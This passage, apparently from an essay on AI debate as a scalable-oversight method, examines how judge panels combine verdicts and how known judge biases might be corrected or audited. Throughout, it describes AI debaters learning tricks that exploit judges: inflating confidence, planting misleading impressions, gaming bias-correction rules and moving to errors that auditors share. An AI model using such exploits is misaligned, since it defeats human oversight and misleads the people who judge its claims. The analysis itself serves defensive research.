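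Weighting keeps all the answers and lets the more reliable ones count for more. For independent judges who are right with known probabilities, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is

ln(p / (1 − p))

A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The more accurate judge should therefore prevail even when five of the less accurate ones disagree. This formula uses the judges' actual accuracy, so their reported confidence is a good substitute only if it rises with accuracy.

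A shared bias can break that link by making the judges who are wrong more confident than those who are right. The 90% answer to the fraud question feels obvious, while a judge who works through the counts may worry about having made a mistake. Suppose three judges on a panel of five reach the right answer with a confidence of 50 each, and the other two neglect the base rate and reach the wrong answer with a confidence of 90 each. The right answer wins a plain vote, 3 to 2, but loses the confidence-weighted vote, 150 to 180. If judges with the bias are twice as confident as the rest, they control the weighted vote when they make up more than a third of the panel.

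Debaters can also learn to make judges more confident. When people in Carro's study heard from a single adviser, their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, although their accuracy didn't improve. If votes weighted by confidence determine the reward, a debater gains by making the judges who already support it more confident, whether or not they are right.

A confidence filter can encourage such a trick even while it improves average accuracy. Suppose 5% of debates contain a trick that always leaves the judge both wrong and very confident. In the other debates, the judge is right 65% of the time. The judge is very confident in a quarter of those debates, and right in 80% of that quarter. Keeping only the very confident verdicts raises accuracy from 62% to 66%. But it also raises the share of verdicts that reward the trick from 5% to 17%, because the filter removes most ordinary verdicts and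 none of the tricked ones.

Another option is to estimate each judge's reliability instead of asking the judge for it. Li, Wang and colleagues did this in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) for ten language models that scored summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. For each model, they trained a predictor that used features such as the text's length, readability and topic to estimate how likely the model's score was to be close to a human expert's. For each text, the system then picked the judges predicted to be most reliable and weighted their scores accordingly. Performance was best with about five to eight judges and declined slightly with more.

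A judge can't gain influence in this system by sounding sure, but the system counts judges as reliable when they agree with human experts. If all the experts overlook students who drop out, the system will learn to favour judges who overlook them too.

### Rules other than a simple majority

*RoPoLL* shows that a single corrupted judge can move a panel's average score by any amount when scores have no upper limit, and proposes a more robust method that tolerates corruption in up to half the panel. The median illustrates the idea. If four judges give an argument 20 out of 100 and a corrupted one gives it 100, the average is 36 but the median is still 20. The median protects against failures in a minority of judges, such as one model that flatters the debater. But if four of the five judges share a bias, the median will reflect that bias even if the fifth judge is right.

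Designers could also let a minority of judges block a claim. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET research centre at the National University of Singapore, studied model judges that accepted nearly everything they saw. Majority voting helped only a little, and treating an output as suspect if even a few judges flagged it worked much better. Suppose each of five independent judges accepts 98% of true claims and 80% of false ones. A majority vote accepts 94% of the false claims. If a single objection blocks a claim, only 33% of false claims get through, along with 90% of true ones.

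With a veto, a false claim about flagged transactions would have to fool the accountants as well as the investigators. But Bob would need to persuade only one judge to reject a true claim. If he succeeds with each judge 20% of the time, an honest Alice convinces all five only 33% of the time. A veto therefore suits judges who are too easily satisfied, as long as they aren't also easily talked into objecting.

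A unanimous vote can be a warning sign. According to *When Consensus Acquits*, the standard theory of collective verdicts assumes that judges form their views independently, so each extra vote for conviction makes guilt more likely. But this reasoning can fail if someone may have captured the whole court. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaism, acquitted defendants whom every judge had voted to convict.

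A trick that works on every judge could have the same effect in a debate. Suppose half of all claims are true, and each of 23 judges independently accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Suppose also that one false claim in 100 contains a trick that persuades every judge. All 23 judges then accept only 0.6% of true claims but 1% of false ones, so a claim with unanimous support is more likely to be false than true, while a claim that wins by 18 votes to 5 is almost certainly true. Real panels also agree unanimously because many questions are easy, so unanimity is less suspicious in practice than in this example. To use unanimity as a warning, designers would need to know how often panels agree on questions of similar difficulty when nobody is trying to fool them.

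## Detecting and correcting biases that are already known

A diverse panel can help even when nobody knows which mistakes its members make. But psychologists have documented many biases in detail, and designers who know what a bias looks like can address it specifically. They can change what the judge sees, choose judges who are less prone to the bias, train judges to resist it, correct verdicts afterwards, or re-examine a sample of them.

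### Swapping the speakers

Some judges favour whoever speaks first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, judges were right 63% of the time when the debater with the true answer spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. The experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so part of this gap may come from differences between the stories.

The standard correction for position bias is to have the judge assess each pair of arguments in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting the verdict if it is the same both times and recording a tie otherwise. Suppose Alice's case seems stronger to the judge than Bob's by s, and speaking first adds b to a debater's apparent strength. Alice's apparent lead is s + b when she speaks first and s − b when Bob does. The average is s, so the position effect cancels, and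 the two verdicts agree whenever s is larger than b in magnitude.

This rule can produce many ties. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of twelve model judges in several languages, the judges kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the responses were swapped, so about a third would become ties. They chose whichever response came first in both orders 15.0% of the time, and whichever came second 4.2% of the time. A judge can also be unstable without favouring either position much. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models decide legal disputes, and reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Consistent favouritism towards one position explained only part of these changes.

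Choosing the order of the debaters at random may be enough to correct for position bias in a debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues found this bias in model judges, especially weaker ones, and recommended judging both orders. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, generating new debates for the reverse order. This required twice as many debates, slightly reduced the variance and made no significant difference to accuracy. A random order gives each debater the same chance of the better position, which turns a systematic error into noise. It is also better suited to human judges, who can't forget the first version before they read the second.

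Neither method makes the judge more perceptive. In the detective-story experiment, swapping would have removed the advantage of speaking first, but the judges would have been right only 52% of the time (the average of 63% and 41%), barely better than chance.

Swapping the speaking order also fails to cancel the position effect if one side benefits more from speaking first. Suppose an honest debater would win 60% of the time without any position effect. Speaking first raises that to 70%, but a liar who speaks first can plant a misleading impression that lowers the honest debater's win rate to 40%. The average over both orders is 55%, which is still five points below the original 60%.

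### Restating probabilities as counts

Base-rate neglect depends heavily on the wording of the question. Psychologists use the term natural frequencies for counts that come from a single group of cases and so already reflect the base rate. In the fraud example, these are the 90 flagged frauds and 891 flagged honest transactions out of 10,000. The judge only has to compare the 90 frauds with the total of 981 flagged transactions.

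Not every count preserves the base rate. Alice could say that the detector flags 90 of every 100 frauds and only 9 of every 100 honest transactions. Both figures are true, but they use groups of equal size and so omit how common fraud is. A judge who adds them up will conclude that 90 of 99 flagged transactions, or 91%, are fraudulent. A rule that requires counts therefore has to specify which counts, and designers may prefer to have software produce them.

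McDowell and Jacobs (2017) measured the benefit of natural frequencies in a meta-analysis of 35 papers with 9,611 participants. Jacobs (2021) presents it in full in *On the Significance of Information*. In the simplest kind of study, an estimated 4% of people solved such problems when they saw conditional probabilities (95% confidence interval 1% to 14%), and 24% did when they saw natural frequencies (13% to 40%). The odds of a right answer were about seven times as high with natural frequencies. The table adds the estimates for conditions that made a large difference.

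| Condition | Right with probabilities | Right with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest study design | 4% | 24% |
| Same, with a visual aid | 26% | 47% |
| People with low numeracy | 4% | 26% |
| People with high numeracy | 15% | 51% |
| No incentive | 10% | 41% |
| Payment for correct answers | 21% | 64% |

The last four rows come from smaller sets of studies, so their starting points differ and some of the estimates are very uncertain.

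Even a sevenfold improvement in the odds of a correct answer can leave most people wrong. If 24% of judges answer correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote of five judges is right only 9% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is almost never right. If 64% answer correctly, a majority vote of five is right 75% of the time. A better presentation therefore helps a panel most when it raises individual accuracy above one half. The studies may understate how well judges would do in a debate, because participants had to give a figure, which counted as right only if it was exact or close. A judge who estimates that 20% of flagged customers are frauds has the wrong number but still knows that most of them are honest.

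*Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) examines what the other 76% do. Many participants converted the counts back into probabilities and got lost in the harder calculation. Weber and colleagues suggest that years of school statistics had taught them to treat probabilities as the proper method, perhaps the only legitimate one. Bob's 10,000 transactions may not help a judge who immediately turns them into percentages. The judge could instead give the two counts and leave the division to a computer.

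### Choosing and training judges

Irving and Askell proposed in 2019 that developers look for people who judge well and train others to judge well. Selecting judges requires a test with known answers. A developer would need to test about four applicants for each judge if the test gives the fraud problem in counts and 24% pass, or about 25 if it gives the problem in probabilities and 4% pass. A company that needs only a few hundred judges can afford either.

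Numeracy is an obvious thing to test. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave Bayesian reasoning problems to 342 college students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who were good with numbers. The meta-analysis doesn't clearly support that pattern, because its estimate for people with low numeracy also rises with natural frequencies, from 4% to 26%. But the confidence interval around the 26% runs from nearly 0% to 97%, which is too wide to contradict Chapman and Liu. Both studies suggest that numerate judges do better with natural frequencies.

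A test screens judges only for the biases it covers. In the panel of fraud investigators and accountants, the investigators neglected base rates but noticed when people were missing from a file. A base-rate test would reject the investigators and fill the panel with accountants, who would all approve the caffeine study because they would overlook its missing students. The new panel would do better on the fraud question but worse overall if debaters turned to studies like that one.

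The effects of training can last, at least for one narrow skill. According to Jacobs, people in a 2001 study by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer learned either to apply Bayes' rule or to work with natural frequencies (counts of cases). At a later follow-up, the group trained on counts still did well with or without an incentive, while the group trained on the rule did well only with one.

Training is less certain to transfer to other problems, and a learned method can even get in the way. Weber and colleagues describe a 1942 experiment in which Abraham Luchins taught people a complicated way to measure out water with three jars. Most kept using it on later problems that had a much simpler solution, and many failed a problem that only the simple method could solve. A judge who has learned to look for missing base rates might look for them in an argument whose flaw is somewhere else.

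Designers could also train judges to notice manipulation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, only 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulated side. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. If noticing the manipulation caused that difference, training every judge to notice it might lower the overall rate of choosing the manipulated side from about 58% to 48%. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and judges may have been more willing to call a side biased once they had decided against it.

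The same researchers suggest checklists that make judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. Among the 242 people who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is again only a correlation, and it may not extend beyond detective stories. The researchers add that similar tools have reduced the variation between judges in court. Less variation is good if judges are making fewer mistakes, but a checklist with no question about who dropped out of a study could also make judges agree on the wrong answer.

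### Modelling the judge's errors

If designers can't remove a bias, they can try to measure it and allow for it. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, distinguishes a judge's ability to tell true claims from false ones and the judge's overall willingness to accept claims. It uses the hit rate, which is the share of true claims the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of false claims the judge accepts.

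The theory assumes that every claim gives the judge an impression of some strength, that true claims tend to give stronger impressions, and that both kinds vary along bell curves of the same width. The judge accepts a claim if the impression is stronger than a threshold. Let z convert a rate into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) ≈ 1. Then

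d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves. It is zero for a judge who can't tell true from false. The criterion is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the threshold is halfway between the curves and negative when the judge accepts too readily.

Suppose a judge accepts 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones when the debaters use plain language, and 84% and 50% when they use jargon. Her sensitivity (d′) is about 1 in both cases, but her criterion falls from 0 to −0.5. Jargon has made her more lenient without making her worse at telling true claims from false ones. The designers could ask her for a rating instead of a yes or no, and require a higher rating when a claim contains jargon. Her false-alarm rate on those claims would return to 31%. If half the claims are true,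 though, her accuracy would rise only from 67% to 69%, because correcting her criterion doesn't increase her sensitivity.

A judge who neglects base rates may have negative sensitivity. If he accepts 20% of true claims about flagged transactions and 80% of false ones, his d′ is about −1.7, and the designers would do better to reverse his verdicts on such claims. But debaters could exploit this rule. Alice could take a false claim that the judge would correctly reject and word it so that the software classifies it as a base-rate question. The software would then reverse his rejection, and Alice would win.

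The estimates also need many claims with known answers. With 50 true and 50 false claims, the 95% confidence interval for a d′ of 1 runs from about 0.5 to 1.5. The designers would need a separate estimate for every kind of claim on which they want to correct the judge's answers. Like any score based on one answer per question, d′ can't show whether the judge would make the same mistakes again.

A forum essay from 2025 proposes building such measurements into the debate. The judge would rate every subclaim for truth and confidence before choosing a winner. One debater would be trained on records of human behaviour in psychology experiments to exploit human biases. A third model with the same training would give each subclaim a risk score. The system would either withhold high-risk subclaims or show them with a warning and ask the judge to reconsider. Nobody has tested the proposal, and its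 author leaves open whether a model trained on short laboratory tasks could recognise manipulation in a free-form argument.

Such a model would also have a base-rate problem. Suppose 5% of subclaims are manipulative, and the model flags 80% of those and 10% of the honest ones. Only about 30% of its flags would be correct, so withholding every flagged subclaim would remove more than two honest ones for each manipulative one. Showing a warning instead does less harm when a flag is wrong, but it may also be less effective against manipulation.

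It can also be hard to tell how much of a preference is bias. In *PRIMEAPE*, model judges chose the longer of two responses 64.9% of the time, while people chose it 60.2% of the time on the same comparisons. Correcting the models to 50% would assume that length is unrelated to quality, while correcting them to 60.2% would copy people's preference, including any bias in it.

### Auditing what debaters ask

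Designers can look for judges' errors by giving a random sample of leaf questions from recent debates to a better-resourced team, perhaps several specialists with a week for each question. The sample has to come from the distribution of questions that debate induces, not from everyday questions.

If the judge's true error rate is ε, the chance that n random questions contain no errors is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below ε after finding none, the designers need this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

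n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε

The team needs a larger sample if it finds a few errors:

| Error rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 questions | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

At a week per question, 299 questions already take a team nearly six years, so a bound of 0.1% is practical only for the quickest questions. The team would also have to repeat the audit whenever further training changed what the debaters ask.

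UK AISI warns that human auditors find it hard to stay attentive when nearly everything they check is fine, as it would be in an audit with an error rate of 1%. Auditors who see the judge's answer may also come to believe it. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. Both problems should be smaller if the auditors answer each question without seeing the judge's answer and someone else compares the two.

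An audit counts the team's disagreements with the judge, though, and the designers want to know how often the judge is wrong. If the team catches 80% of the judge's mistakes, a bound of 1% on disagreements becomes a bound of 1.25% on errors. The designers could estimate the team's catch rate by secretly including questions that the judge got wrong and whose answers they know. But they may not know the answers to the questions that matter most. Voudouris and colleagues list expertise-limited verification among the bottlenecks in human supervision, and extra time doesn't help a team that lacks the necessary expertise. A larger sample also doesn't reveal mistakes that the team shares with the judge.

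Audits could also discourage tricks if they affected the reward, but the penalty would have to be severe. Suppose a trick raises a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, and the team audits 1% of debates and always detects the trick in those. If the only penalty is losing the debate, a debater who uses the trick still wins 89% of the time. To remove the incentive to use it, the penalty would have to be about 39 times the reward for a win. The team would also impose that penalty on any honest debater it wrongly accused.

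### When debaters move to another error

Correcting one bias changes which arguments win most often. In the simple model of training described earlier, the debater came to prefer a rare trick that won 90% of the time after 18 steps. If the designers remove that trick completely, but another equally rare one wins 80% of the time, the debater comes to prefer the second trick after 24 steps, so the correction delays the problem by six steps. Something similar happened in the DeepMind experiment, where the critic still learned to nitpick after a word limit stopped it from winning through length.

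Corrections can still help, because tricks that win less often spread more slowly, and a trick that wins no more often than an honest argument doesn't spread at all. Designers could alternate between training and audits, correcting for each new trick as the audit team finds it. With luck, honest arguments would eventually win most often. But the debaters could instead learn to exploit an error that the audit team shares with the judge. The audits would then find fewer and fewer disagreements, just as they would if the corrections had worked.
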